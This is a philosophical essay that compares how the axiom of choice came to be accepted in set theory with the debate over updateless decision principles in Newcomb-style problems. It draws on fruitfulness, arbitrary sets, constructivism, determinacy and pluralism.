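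Yudkowsky and Soares add that a causal decision theorist would change her method only for future predictions, and would still two-box if the predictor had already examined her. They think a correct theory should endorse its own continued use. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time as rational.

An engineer can build an updateless principle into a machine without believing it. She can be a causal decision theorist who expects the design to cause good results. Her need for the principle is therefore weaker evidence for it, but the principle might still spread. The axiom of choice also spread partly through the work of people who did not always believe it.

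### Promises and plans

One could also argue for updateless principles from everyday life, much as Zermelo argued for the axiom of choice from mathematicians' tacit use of it. Like the hitchhiker who pays the driver, people keep promises after the other person has done their part, repay strangers they will never meet again, and carry out plans when the original reason for making them has passed.

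Greene discusses several philosophers who defend habits of this kind as rational. David Gauthier proposed that if following a plan maximises expected utility at one time, the agent should carry out its later steps. Edward McClennen described a *resolute chooser*, who acts on an earlier resolution because it was the best one to make. Michael Bratman gave an influential account of why it is rational to form intentions and keep them.

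However, these habits mostly support something weaker than an updateless principle. McClennen's agent must actually have made a resolution. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent hears about the prediction only when the boxes are already there, so it has no resolution to keep. Greene points out that it will therefore two-box. An updateless agent does whatever would have been best to resolve, even if it never resolved anything. Suppose the driver had read the traveller's character and rescued him without asking for a promise. Many people who think the traveller should keep a promise to pay might not think he owes $1,000 here, but an updateless traveller would still pay if the rescue depended on the driver's prediction that he would.

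Updateless principles also differ from Gauthier's later, narrower view on threats. In that view, an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never committed to the plan. The hitchhiker passes this test, because without the commitment he would probably be dead. Someone whose threat has failed usually does not, because carrying it out adds to the loss. An updateless agent carries out the threat anyway if that was the best policy in advance. Everyday respect for promises gives little support for carrying out failed threats.

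Causal decision theorists can also explain the habits without any new principle. One explanation is reputation, since people who keep their word are more likely to be trusted. Another, which Wolfgang Schwarz gives in *On Functional Decision Theory*, is that people care about more than their own gain. In his example, two clones each face prison. If both stay silent, each gets one year, and if both confess, each gets five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish prisoner does better by confessing, whatever her clone does, but a prisoner who minds her clone's years as much as her own never does worse by staying silent.

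| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 2 years in total | 10 years in total |
| **Confess** | 10 years in total | 10 years in total |

Staying silent is now never worse and sometimes better, so even a causal decision theorist stays silent. Similarly, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and if the blackmailer knows this, he will probably leave her alone. Schwarz says that to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal decision theorist who cares about others. That agent would still two-box, but he thinks Newcomb's problem almost never arises in practice.

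This explanation fits the common view that the hitchhiker should pay but that an agent facing two full transparent boxes should take both. The predictor has not saved anyone's life, so there is less reason to feel gratitude or a duty to repay her. If people were tacitly following an updateless principle, they would probably give up the $1,000 in both cases.

The argument from tacit use is therefore weaker here than it was for the axiom of choice. The countable additivity of Lebesgue's measure needs a form of choice, but nobody has shown that keeping promises needs an updateless principle. Promise-keeping may be more like the theorem about convergent subsequences, which seems to need the axiom but can be proved without it.

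### The nearest match to Steinitz's theorem

The hitchhiker's rescue is decision theory's closest counterpart to Steinitz's theorem about algebraic closures. A selfish traveller will probably live if he follows an updateless principle, and die if he reasons causally and cannot commit himself in advance. Concern for others cannot explain this difference, and Schwarz concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes with functional decision theory.

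This case is stronger than Steinitz's in one respect, because a causal decision theorist wants to survive as much as anyone, while Lebesgue could do without theorems about objects that nobody could define. It is weaker in another, because she can agree, without accepting any updateless principle, that travellers who pay are more likely to survive. The critics of the axiom, by contrast, could not use Steinitz's theorem as an established result without accepting the axiom, or at least some weaker form of choice.

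## The view that fruitfulness is the wrong kind of reason

Algebraists valued the axiom of choice for its theorems, and defenders of updateless principles value them for the money and rescues they bring. Some philosophers think such benefits are the wrong kind of reason for accepting a principle. *The price of mathematical scepticism* (Levy 2022) gives "Cleopatra ate an even number of grapes" as an example of a statement with no evidence for or against it. Offering a fortune to anyone who believed it would make the belief worth having, but would not provide evidence about the grapes.

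In set theory, some hold that the axiom was already part of the idea of an arbitrary set, so it did not need to be justified by its later success. In decision theory, causalists hold that an agent can profit by choosing irrationally, so success is not enough to justify a principle of choice. The first claim would deprive one-boxers of their best precedent, and the second would answer their argument even if the axiom was justified by its success.

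### The idea of an arbitrary set

A definable set has a rule or formula that picks out its members, but an arbitrary set need not have one. In a 1934 lecture in Geneva, the Swiss logician Paul Bernays explained arbitrary sets by comparing them with finite ones. To form a subset of a finite set, one decides for each element whether to include it. A set with four elements therefore has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 subsets. Bernays described a set of whole numbers as the result of infinitely many such independent decisions, one for each number. Nobody could make all these decisions, but on this view the set exists anyway.

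The axiom of choice follows almost at once. Suppose the four elements form two pairs, {a, b} and {c, d}. Of the 16 subsets, four contain exactly one member of each pair: {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}. With *n* pairs, 2ⁿ of the 4ⁿ subsets do. Now suppose there are infinitely many pairs, like Russell's socks. If every combination of decisions gives a set, then some of these sets contain exactly one sock from each pair. This holds even without a rule for choosing the socks, because a subset does not have to be defined by a rule.

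Levy makes the same point about functions. He thinks of a function from A to B as a collection of independent arbitrary choices, one member of B for each member of A. If every member of A has at least one suitable partner in B, some function gives each of them a suitable partner. Levy insists that the axiom of choice is part of this intuition, not an addition to it. Zermelo's first statement of the axiom, in 1904, suggests the same idea. In the passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he asks the reader to imagine an "arbitrary element" attached to each subset, and says the number of ways to do this is "certainly different from 0".

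Ferreirós (2011) concludes in *On Arbitrary sets and ZFC* that the axiom of choice is "a most central and natural" principle for anyone who wants a theory of arbitrary sets. He also argues that mathematicians had strong motives for wanting one, especially in the study of the real numbers. A set of whole numbers can represent a real number, for example by listing the positions of the 1s in its binary expansion. No language has enough formulas to define every real number, so a mathematician who accepts all the real numbers has already accepted sets that nobody can define.

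Ferreirós writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Early Development of Set Theory* that arbitrary subsets were one of the main inspirations for Cantor and Dedekind, although neither made the idea explicit. They had learned to think this way from Dirichlet and Riemann, who allowed functions that follow no formula. The axiom of choice is the only one of the usual axioms that explicitly requires some arbitrary subsets to exist. Ferreirós finds it ironic that mathematicians treated it as a dubious hypothesis for decades and ritually mentioned it whenever a theorem depended on it.

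If this account is right, the axiom's usefulness drew attention to it but did not justify it. Steinitz and Sierpiński found places where mathematicians were relying on arbitrary sets, but anyone who clearly understood the idea of an arbitrary set in 1904 already had sufficient reason to accept the axiom. This would also explain why Cantor used it without noticing.

Levy goes further and denies that success can ever justify a mathematical belief. He accepts only proof and intuition as grounds. His example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By 2022 it had held for every even number up to about 4 × 10¹⁸, but Levy thinks we should not believe it even for the next even number until someone checks. By this standard, meeting Gödel's criterion of success gives us no reason to believe an axiom. But in a passage that McCallum quotes, Gödel claimed only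 that success allows "a probable decision" about an axiom's truth, and Levy's standard seems too strict for probable judgements. Levy sets aside the fact that mathematicians rely on inductive evidence whenever they trust a proof that a colleague or a computer has checked.

### The critics' concept of a set

Borel, Baire and Lebesgue were working with a different concept of set, and it led to good mathematical results, so the argument from arbitrary sets does not show that they overlooked something obvious. In 1898 Borel introduced what are now called Borel sets, the sets of real numbers that can be built from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. In 1905 Lebesgue studied the levels of the hierarchy these sets form. In 1916 Felix Hausdorff and Pavel Alexandrov independently proved that every uncountable Borel set is the same size as the set of all real numbers, so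 Cantor's conjecture holds for Borel sets. Mathematicians still study definable sets of real numbers, in a field called descriptive set theory.

Someone who thinks of sets in this way has no reason to find the axiom obvious. For them, a choice function for all the nonempty sets of real numbers would need a definition, and nobody had one. Baire denied that an infinite set comes with all its subsets already supplied, and so directly rejected the concept that Bernays later described.

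There are also positions in between. Levy distinguishes an arbitrary sequence, whose terms are picked one after another, from an arbitrary function, which may require uncountably many choices at once. The first idea supports dependent choice and the second supports the full axiom. A person could accept only the first, which is roughly the compromise the Paris analysts reached. Bernays did not think one attitude suited all of mathematics. Parsons's *Remarks on Two Papers of Paul Bernays* describes Bernays's Platonism, the practice of treating mathematical objects as if they existed independently of us, as a method that works in some branches and not in others.

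Levy argues that stopping at sequences gives critics reason to doubt third-order arithmetic, the theory of natural numbers, sets of natural numbers, and sets of such sets. He thinks the only good ground for believing this theory free of contradiction is the intuition of an arbitrary function, so anyone who doubts the axiom of choice should also doubt that the theory is consistent. Critics can avoid this conclusion by treating the theory's long use without a contradiction as good evidence of its consistency, but that is the kind of inductive reason Levy rejects.

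The axiom of choice is less closely tied to the idea of an arbitrary set than it first appears. It holds in Gödel's constructible universe, where every set is definable in his sense, so ZFC does not rule out that all sets are definable in this way. This fits Ferreirós's conclusion that the standard axioms capture the idea of an arbitrary set rather badly. Mathematicians can accept the axiom without this idea, even though the idea gives them a reason to accept it.

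### Why one-boxers are rich

One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In a 1981 article that takes its title from the second half of that question, David Lewis replied that two-boxers never had the chance to be rich. The predictor had reserved the million for people she expected to choose irrationally, and by the time anyone chose, the money was either there or not. Gibbard and Harper had reached a similar conclusion in 1978.

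Suppose that 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers face the predictor, and she is right about 99 of each.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-boxers** | 99 people get $1,000,000 | 1 person gets $0 | $990,000 |
| **Two-boxers** | 1 person gets $1,001,000 | 99 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

The one-boxers' average is 90 times higher. But two-boxers did $1,000 better than one-boxers, both among people who faced a full box and among people who faced an empty one. The averages differ so much only because nearly all the full boxes went to one-boxers. On Lewis's view, comparing the averages is like judging two card players by their winnings when one of them always gets the better hand.

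Joyce develops the reply in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), using a version of the problem that he adapted from Jordan Howard Sobel. A psychologist stops you on a Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 in your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept it. Greene thinks this version shows very clearly how little refusing can achieve. There is no mysterious box to open, and turning down the bill plainly doesn't change your bank balance.

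In Joyce's dialogue, Rachel takes the $1,000 bill and Irene refuses it. Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich. Rachel answers that the psychologist knew she was the kind of person who would take the bill, so $1,000 was the most she could have got that day. When Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her, Rachel can admit that she does, since people like Irene get the million. Joyce points out that this is a wish to have had Irene's options, and Rachel can have it while thinking that Irene used those options badly by refusing the bill when she could have had both it and the million.

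This reply answers the charge that causal decision theory defeats itself. Rachel does as well as she can with what she has, and she can explain why Irene has more. However, the reply assumes that refusing the bill is irrational, so it cannot persuade someone who doubts that. Greene's proposal to test decision theories instead of acts directly challenges this assumption. Rachel can accept all his results about which theories make people rich and still deny that they bear on which act to choose.

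Evidential decision theorists cannot dismiss Lewis's reply either, because they need it themselves. As Greene notes, they take both boxes when the boxes are transparent, and usually end up with $1,000 while functional decision theorists get $1,000,000. To defend this choice, they have to say, as Lewis did, that the $1,000,000 was never available to them. The appeal to riches therefore supports updateless principles better than it supports evidential decision theory.

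### Useful dispositions and rational acts

Schwarz calls it standard lore in decision theory that one can be better off irrational. In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet if you pay him $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again. Functional decision theorists say you should refuse, because people who refuse rarely face blackmail. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it.

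Whether refusers do better depends on how one measures success. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse lose everything. But refusers may do better over their whole lives, because fewer of them face blackmailers at all. Schwarz thinks this second comparison answers an engineer's question about which rule to build into an agent that should do well over its lifetime. The answer depends on the agent's environment, since somebody might offer good options only to causal decision theorists, so it does not show which theory is correct.

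Derek Parfit had made a related point in 1984, using the example of a robber who threatens a man's family to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily so irrational that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational. Gauthier disagreed about the general lesson. In the passage Greene quotes, Gauthier calls a disposition rational if an agent who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other, and he held that acting on such a disposition is also rational. Parfit's case shows that this principle is far from obvious. A defender can reply that the drugged man no longer reasons at all, whereas someone who refuses to pay a blackmailer may be following a rule she fully understands.

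Mathematicians face a similar gap between adopting an axiom and knowing that it is true. Hamkins (2024), in *How the Continuum Hypothesis Could Have Been a Fundamental Axiom*, quotes Timothy Williamson's remark that set theorists could not settle Cantor's conjecture by tossing a coin to decide whether to add it or its negation to their axioms, since they would gain a new axiom but no new knowledge. Lewis's explanation of the one-boxers' wealth also has a counterpart in mathematics. Adding an independent axiom always allows more proofs, whether or not the axiom is true, so the number of new theorems alone is poor evidence for it.

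But the charge that usefulness is the wrong kind of reason is more convincing in decision theory than in set theory, because the benefits arise differently. A predictor gives one-boxers the million because of what she expects them to do. The benefits of the axiom of choice come from what it implies and don't depend on anyone believing it. As Sierpiński's survey showed, a sceptic who assumes the axiom for the sake of argument can derive exactly the same results as a believer. Mathematicians can also learn something about the axiom itself from the quality of those implications, such as whether they unify a subject or simplify proofs of known facts.

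### How use changes concepts

The contrast between justifying an axiom by the concept it describes and justifying it by its usefulness may be too sharp. Mathematicians did not always think of functions as arbitrary. Some of Riemann's opponents insisted on formulas, and analysts adopted the broader concept partly because they could do more with it. Ferreirós traces the idea of an arbitrary set to the same needs of analysis. If mathematicians began to study arbitrary sets because the concept was useful, then the axiom's intrinsic justification depends on an earlier extrinsic one.

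A defender of intrinsic justification can answer that what a concept implies does not depend on why analysts adopted it. Similarly, chess players may have changed the rules to make the game more exciting, but a move is legal now because the rules allow it. This answer works well if all consistent concepts of a set are equally legitimate. It works less well for someone who thinks only one is correct, because she must explain why it is the concept of an arbitrary set, and the most obvious explanation is that this concept made better mathematics possible.

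Hamkins suggests that use can also change which arguments people find convincing. He notes that many regard the axiom of choice as justified by its applications, while set theorists also defend it by appeal to the concept of an arbitrary set. In his imagined history of Cantor's conjecture, mathematicians first need the conjecture and then come to find it natural. He attributes this to "basic human rationalizing nature", which makes it easier to believe an axiom is true in itself once one is convinced it is necessary.

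The dates for the axiom of choice only partly fit this pattern. Bernays explained arbitrary sets in 1934, 24 years after Steinitz's paper, and by then algebraists already depended on the axiom. But Hadamard had defended undefined functions in 1905, before most of the applications existed. The axiom's success seems to have made an existing view more popular.

Both sides can use Hamkins's remark. Supporters of fruitfulness can say that intuitions about axioms can change, so a principle that looks odd today may look natural after decades of use. Their opponents can say that rationalisation is not a way to find the truth. Maddy is unmoved by this worry because she doubts that obviousness was ever the main support for an axiom. In Quanta Magazine (2026), she describes the view that axioms are "obvious or intuitive or conceptual truths" as a tempting place to stop.

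Nothing similar has happened to updateless principles yet. In 2020, half a century after Nozick's article, slightly more philosophers still favored two-boxing than one-boxing. The transparent version of the problem provokes stronger reactions. Greene reports that Frank Arntzenius calls people who leave the visible $1,000 behind "insane", and Schwarz uses the same word for the advice to refuse the blackmailer. But these principles have had much less practical use than the axiom had by 1934, so their usefulness has had little chance to change anyone's intuitions.

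### Two concepts of choice

Causal decision theorists could try to copy the argument from arbitrary sets. They could say that choosing rationally just means picking the best available option, and that an option which is better whatever the facts are must be the best. Two-boxing would then follow from the concept of rational choice, as the axiom of choice follows from the concept of an arbitrary set, and the one-boxers' riches would be irrelevant.

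The example of the student who decided not to study shows that dominance reasoning needs a restriction. Causal decision theorists require only that the act not affect the facts, while evidential decision theorists require that it not be evidence about them. The idea of choosing the best option does not by itself determine which restriction is correct.

Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve defend a principle that comes close to a neutral version of dominance. If an agent lacks some information but can tell that it would regard the same option as best whatever the information turned out to be, it should choose that option. An evidential decision theorist violates this principle in Newcomb's problem. She would take both boxes if she knew the opaque one was full or knew it was empty, but she takes only the opaque one when she does not know. A causal decision theorist satisfies the principle by always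 taking both boxes. But as Greene points out, so does someone who always takes one box, even when both are transparent. The principle therefore counts against evidential decision theory but does not help settle the dispute between causal and functional decision theorists.

The argument for two-boxing also needs the assumption that an agent should hold fixed everything its act does not affect. Like the idea that every combination of decisions gives a set, this assumption leads immediately to the conclusion once someone grants it. Functional decision theorists deny it because they do not hold accurate predictions fixed. McClennen expresses the hope behind many such views when he calls for an account of rationality "as a positive capacity, not a liability".

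Ordinary language gives causal decision theorists some support. Suppose the right-hand box is transparent and you can see that it is empty. Schwarz asks what would happen if you took only that box, and the natural answer is that you would have an empty box. Functional decision theorists sometimes write as if you would find a million in it. Following Terry Horgan, Schwarz allows that if the predictor is very reliable, the question can be read so that the answer is a million, because we imagine that she would have predicted differently, but he thinks the first reading is more natural. He therefore advises functional decision theorists to stop making claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and to ask directly what would follow if their theory recommended something else.

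If they take this advice, they have their own concept, which they can state without contradicting anyone's ordinary beliefs about boxes. The causal concept still seems closer to what people normally mean by choosing, since an agent in front of the boxes normally thinks it is deciding what to do now. Lebesgue could have made much the same objection in 1905, when many mathematicians were used to functions defined by formulas, but the less familiar concept became standard.

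However, mathematicians who adopted arbitrary sets could keep all of Borel's and Lebesgue's work on definable sets and add to it, because every definable set is also an arbitrary set. The functional decision theorists' concept lacks this advantage. Functional and causal decision theorists can both calculate what each act would cause and which policy would have made the agent richest, but an agent standing in front of the boxes cannot combine the two answers, because it must either take the $1,000 or leave it.

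## The view that rival systems can stand side by side

The axiom of choice became standard without ending the dispute over it. Constructive mathematicians, who accept that something exists only when they have a method for finding it, still reject the axiom, and set theorists study other axioms that contradict it. Pluralists see nothing wrong with this, because they think rival systems can each be correct, either about different objects or as answers to different questions. If the axiom succeeded in this way, updateless principles might succeed without refuting causal decision theory.

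### Two principles of choice

Part of the dispute may have come from confusing two principles. In *100 years of Zermelo's axiom of choice*, Martin-Löf (2006) looked for what is objectionable in the axiom by trying to prove it in constructive type theory, a formal system in which a proof that something exists always contains an example.

One form of choice can be proved constructively. A constructive proof that every *i* has a suitable *x* consists of a method for turning any *i* into an *x* and a proof that the *x* is suitable. The method therefore does what a choice function does. The American analyst Errett Bishop noticed this in 1967 and wrote that "a choice is implied by the very meaning of existence". His remark was surprising because L. E. J. Brouwer, the founder of intuitionism, had dismissed Zermelo's proof sixty years earlier.

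Zermelo's axiom also requires a function to give the same answer for every description of the same object. Martin-Löf calls such a function *extensional*. Constructive methods are not always extensional. One example is a method for finding a whole number above a given real number. Constructively, a real number comes as a rule for calculating approximations, so one can take an approximation with an error below 0.5, add 1 and round up. Two rules for the number 3 might give the approximations 2.9 and 3.1, which lead to different but correct answers, 4 and 5.

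Martin-Löf's attempt to prove the axiom fails for this reason. He uses Zermelo's 1908 version, so he needs a subset that shares exactly one element with each of the non-overlapping parts of a set.

1. Give the parts labels, allowing a part to have more than one. Since each part has a member, the provable form of choice gives a method *f* that picks a member *f*(*i*) of the part labelled *i*.
2. Let S₁ be the set of everything that *f* picks. It shares at least one element with each part.
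3. Suppose S₁ also shares an element *y* with the part labelled *i*. Then *y* = *f*(*j*) for some label *j*, so *y* belongs to the part labelled *j* too. The parts do not overlap, so *i* and *j* label the same part.
4. It remains to show that *f*(*i*) = *f*(*j*). But *f* might pick different members of one part under its different labels.

The proof works if one assumes that *f* is extensional. Martin-Löf shows that choice with this assumption is equivalent to Zermelo's axiom, and also to the claim that one can always pick a single representative from each group of objects that count as equal. He calls this ability "miraculous".

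Borel and Lebesgue had objected to making infinitely many choices without a rule. For a constructivist these choices are harmless, because a proof that every set in a collection has a member already supplies the rule. Martin-Löf does not object to the wording of Zermelo's 1904 axiom when he reads it constructively. However, Zermelo used "exists" in a non-constructive sense, in which one can know that a set has a member without being able to produce one. In that sense, even the principle that these choices can be made is a substantial assumption.

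### Diaconescu's theorem

The law of excluded middle is the principle that, for any statement P, either P or its negation is true. Constructive mathematicians do not accept it as a general law, because to prove "P or not P" they would have to prove P or refute it. In 1975 Radu Diaconescu proved that the full axiom of choice implies this law. He worked in topos theory, whose basic logic does not include the law, but the argument also has a short version for sets.

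Let P be any statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Let U be the set of numbers *x* in {0, 1} for which *x* = 0 or P is true. Let V be the set of numbers *x* in {0, 1} for which *x* = 1 or P is true.

1. U contains 0 and V contains 1, so neither set is empty. By the axiom, there is a choice function *f* for the two sets.
2. *f*(U) and *f*(V) are each 0 or 1, so one can check whether they are equal.
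3. If they are equal, then either both are 1, so 1 is in U, or both are 0, so 0 is in V. Each of these is possible only if P is true.
4. If they differ, P is false. If P were true, U and V would both be {0, 1}, and *f* would have picked the same number from both.

Step 4 needs the assumption that Martin-Löf identified. U and V have different descriptions, but *f* must still choose the same element from both if they are the same set. A method that depends on the descriptions could pick 0 from U and 1 from V, and we could infer nothing about P from those choices.

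Without excluded middle, choosing from the two sets U and V needs an axiom, because one cannot say whether they are one set or two until one knows whether P is true. ZF uses classical logic, which includes excluded middle, so it can prove that every finite collection of nonempty sets has a choice function.

Diaconescu's theorem gives constructivists a strong reason to reject the axiom of choice, but it gives most mathematicians no reason to doubt it, because they already accept excluded middle. Both sides can therefore accept the theorem and continue as before. They still disagree about what it takes for something to exist, as Hadamard and Lebesgue did in 1905, but both now know that adding the axiom to constructive mathematics brings in excluded middle.

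### Determinacy

Set theorists who use classical logic have also kept a rival to the axiom of choice, the axiom of determinacy, which Jan Mycielski and Hugo Steinhaus proposed in 1962. It concerns games in which two players take turns naming natural numbers forever, and the first player wins if the resulting sequence is in a given set A of infinite sequences. The axiom of determinacy states that for every such set A, one of the players has a winning strategy.

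The axiom of choice implies that this is false. There are exactly as many strategies as real numbers, and the axiom lets us well-order them so that each strategy has fewer predecessors than there are real numbers. We go through the strategies in this order, deciding for one sequence at a time whether it belongs to A. For each strategy, we choose a still undecided sequence that could result from following it. One always exists, because the opponent can respond in as many ways as there are real numbers, and we have decided fewer sequences than that. We put the sequence outside A if the strategy is for the first player, and inside A if it is for the second. Every strategy then loses at least once, so neither player has a winning strategy.

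But determinacy also implies some choice. Suppose X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on are nonempty sets of infinite sequences. Consider a game in which the first player starts by naming a number *n*, and the second wins if her own moves form a sequence in Xₙ. The first player cannot have a winning strategy, because whatever *n* he names, some sequence in Xₙ would beat him, so by determinacy the second player has one. Her strategy gives a member of Xₙ for each *n*, which is a choice function. Since infinite sequences can represent real numbers, this is countable choice for sets of real numbers, which is much of what the Paris analysts wanted.

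Set theorists could keep both axioms by accepting choice for sets in general and studying determinacy inside a restricted universe called L(ℝ). They build L(ℝ) much like Gödel's constructible universe, but start with all the real numbers. If certain very large infinite sets exist, determinacy holds in L(ℝ), and the full axiom of choice fails there because some of the necessary choice functions lie outside it. A set theorist can take this approach without being a pluralist, since she may think that there is only one complete universe of sets and that L(ℝ) is part of it.

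### Whether the order of discoveries mattered

Justin Clarke-Doane, who co-wrote *Intuition and Observation*, defends a stronger view. *Objectivity and Evaluation* compares asking whether the axiom of choice is true to asking whether Euclid's parallel postulate is true. The postulate is true of Euclidean lines and false of hyperbolic lines, and there is no further question about which lines are the real ones. Zermelo had also compared the two axioms, but only to defend his right to use the axiom of choice without proof.

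Clarke-Doane argues that mathematicians could easily have accepted different axioms. Since Cohen proved that ZF does not imply the axiom of choice, they could have rejected it without contradicting themselves. If there were only one universe of sets, they might have been badly wrong, and it would be hard to explain how they know that the axioms they did accept are true. If the axiom of choice holds in some universes and fails in others, either belief would have been true of some of them.

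Hamkins gives a detailed example of how mathematicians might have adopted another axiom, the continuum hypothesis. ZFC can neither prove nor refute this conjecture of Cantor's about the size of the set of real numbers. Hamkins imagines that Newton and Leibniz had been slightly clearer about infinitesimals, the infinitely small quantities of early calculus, and had placed them in a second number system, now called the hyperreal numbers, that extends the real numbers. In this imagined history, Leibniz writes that infinitesimals fill every conceivable gap in the numbers, and Newton writes that both systems obey the same fundamental laws. Abraham Robinson's work in the 1960s showed that such ideas are coherent and can support the whole of calculus.

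In this history, the hyperreal numbers become as familiar as the real numbers, and mathematicians want to list enough of their properties that any two number systems with those properties have the same structure. Such a list exists for the real numbers. If the continuum hypothesis is true, a precise version of the two principles determines a single hyperreal structure of the same size as the real numbers. ZFC alone does not prove this uniqueness. Mathematicians could therefore have come to see the hypothesis as an axiom that calculus needs.

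Hamkins thinks that no new axiom that everyone accepts will ever settle the continuum hypothesis, because set theorists have worked for decades both in universes where it is true and in universes where it is false. He compares proposing such an axiom to telling people who know Manhattan that only Brooklyn exists. The axiom of choice was in a better position because algebraists depended on it by the 1930s, and Cohen's models in which it fails came only in 1963. If mathematicians had known those models first, more of them might have regarded the axiom as optional.

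The order of discoveries probably mattered less for the axiom of choice than it does for the continuum hypothesis in Hamkins's story. Fraenkel's 1922 models with atoms gave mathematicians some experience of choice failing, but algebraists continued to use the axiom. Steinitz's theorem about algebraic closures needs some form of choice no matter when someone discovers it. Calculus would have needed the continuum hypothesis only if mathematicians had based it on hyperreal numbers instead of limits. A different order might have made the axiom of choice less of a default, but many algebraists would still have wanted it.

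On a pluralist view, the axiom's fruitfulness is a reason to work with the kind of sets that satisfy it, but it does not show that the axiom is true and its negation false. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, says that one question left for the foundations of set theory is which concept of set is "most fruitful for a purpose". An algebraist and a constructivist can answer this differently because they have different purposes.

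### Acts and policies

Decision theorists could try to settle their dispute in a similar way. GreaterWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* contrasts choosing the best policy, as in updateless decision theory, with choosing the best action, as in causal and evidential decision theory. Perhaps the two approaches are correct answers to different questions.

For example, in Parfit's hitchhiker, a causal decision theorist can say that paying is the traveller's better policy but that refusing to pay is his better act. Similarly, a set theorist can say that the axiom of determinacy is true in L(ℝ) but false in the whole universe of sets.

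William MacAskill takes a similar view in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, and Cole Wyeth treats the theory of actions and the theory of policies as separate fields. Schwarz's distinction between judging acts and designing agents also fits this view. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes another way to avoid the conflict, which is to attribute the hard cases to a consideration from outside decision theory, something like "cooperating with your past self". The traveller would pay for much the same reason that people keep promises, and a causal decision theorist could recognise this reason without changing her theory.

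A defender of updateless principles can object that evaluating an act properly requires asking what kind of agent could be in that situation. A causal decision theorist who faces the smoking lesion problem and knows which theory she follows will smoke whether or not she has the lesion, so her smoking is not evidence that she has it. The statistics about smokers in general do not apply to her. If we stipulate that she believes they do, we give her an inaccurate belief, and it seems unfair to judge her theory by what she does with it. To notice this, we have to consider how her whole decision procedure would behave, not only the beliefs and options she has when she acts.

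This objection makes acts and policies harder to separate, but it does not show that updateless principles are correct. Whether they are correct depends on what accurate beliefs require. Suppose a predictor tries to find out what an agent would do by imagining it looking at a full box. On a lenient standard, the imagined agent may be certain that the box is full, and then the updateless policy does best on average. On a stricter standard, the imagined agent must allow that it may exist only in the predictor's imagination. It then has a reason to leave the $1,000 behind even if it chooses by its current beliefs, because its choice may determine whether the real box is full.

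Another objection is that one agent's decisions normally serve shared purposes. The traveller in the desert would pay someone to make sure that he hands over the money later. Once in the city, he would pay a smaller sum to get out of that arrangement. If causal decision theory advises him correctly both times, he is right to pay for the arrangement and right to pay again to undo it. Saying that the two recommendations answer different questions does not remove this conflict, because the same person bears the consequences of both.

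The traveller can reply that he now knows he survived the desert. If he cares only about how things actually turned out, he has a good reason to drop the earlier plan. If he still cares about how he would have fared in the other possibilities, he has a reason to keep to it. The objection is therefore strongest for agents who care about those other possibilities, and many people facing the boxes may not.

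The reconciliation may also leave no overall answer about what to do. In *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False*, Case (2016) rejects a similar view about self-interest and morality, which holds that the two sometimes conflict and that, when they do, there is no single thing a person simply ought to do. Someone holds much the same view about rationality if they say that two-boxing is the rational act, that one-boxing is the rational policy, and that there is nothing more to ask.

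### Clarke-Doane's question

Clarke-Doane argues that pluralism cannot settle practical questions the way it can settle questions about sets. His example is whether to kill one person to save five. He does not discuss Newcomb's problem, but the argument applies to it easily.

Suppose two properties could each guide action: being what one *ought* to do and being what one *ought\** to do. Suppose also that we ought to kill the one and ought\* not to. Both facts can hold, just as the parallel postulate can be true of some lines and false of others. But we still have to decide whether to do what we ought or what we ought\*. Clarke-Doane infers that the fact that we ought to kill the one did not settle what to do even on its own, since if it had, learning that we ought\* not to would not have reopened the question.

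An agent in front of the boxes likewise has to act on either the causal or the updateless standard, whereas a mathematician can use the axiom of choice in the morning and study determinacy in the afternoon. Clarke-Doane concludes that pluralism about what to do makes no sense, because "we can only do one thing". He also concludes that the remaining question is not factual. Following the philosopher Allan Gibbard, he thinks we answer it by adopting an attitude close to an intention.

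In *The Normative Pluriverse*, Eklund (2020) agrees that this kind of pluralism deserves attention but thinks that Clarke-Doane misdescribes both the view and what follows from it. One problem is that alternatives to "ought" are too easy to invent. We could define *ought+* to mean the same as "ought", except that nobody ever ought+ to help someone cross the street on a Thursday. This property exists, but it gives us no reason to hesitate to help someone cross on a Thursday. We care about what we ought to do, and the existence of other properties need not change that.

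Eklund therefore suggests a stricter test. An alternative concept is a serious rival only if its users' language gives it the same role in deliberation that "ought" has in ours, while it applies to different acts. It is not enough for its users to believe that the acts it applies to are right. The concepts used by causal and updateless decision theorists may not pass this test. The two sides seem to share one word, "rational", and disagree about which acts it describes. If so, at least one side is wrong, and the reconciliation misdescribes their dispute.

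Eklund also questions why "what to do" should be exempt from the argument. If there can be an ought\*, there could be a what-to-do\* as well. Clarke-Doane can rule this out if judging what to do is the same as deciding to act, or leads directly to a decision. But then he seems to be saying only that someone can know what she ought to do without deciding to do it, which many philosophers already accept. An agent must give one answer, but it doesn't follow that there is a correct answer, or that every rational agent would give the same one. In Newcomb's problem, two people can each give one answer even if one of them takes one box and the other takes both.

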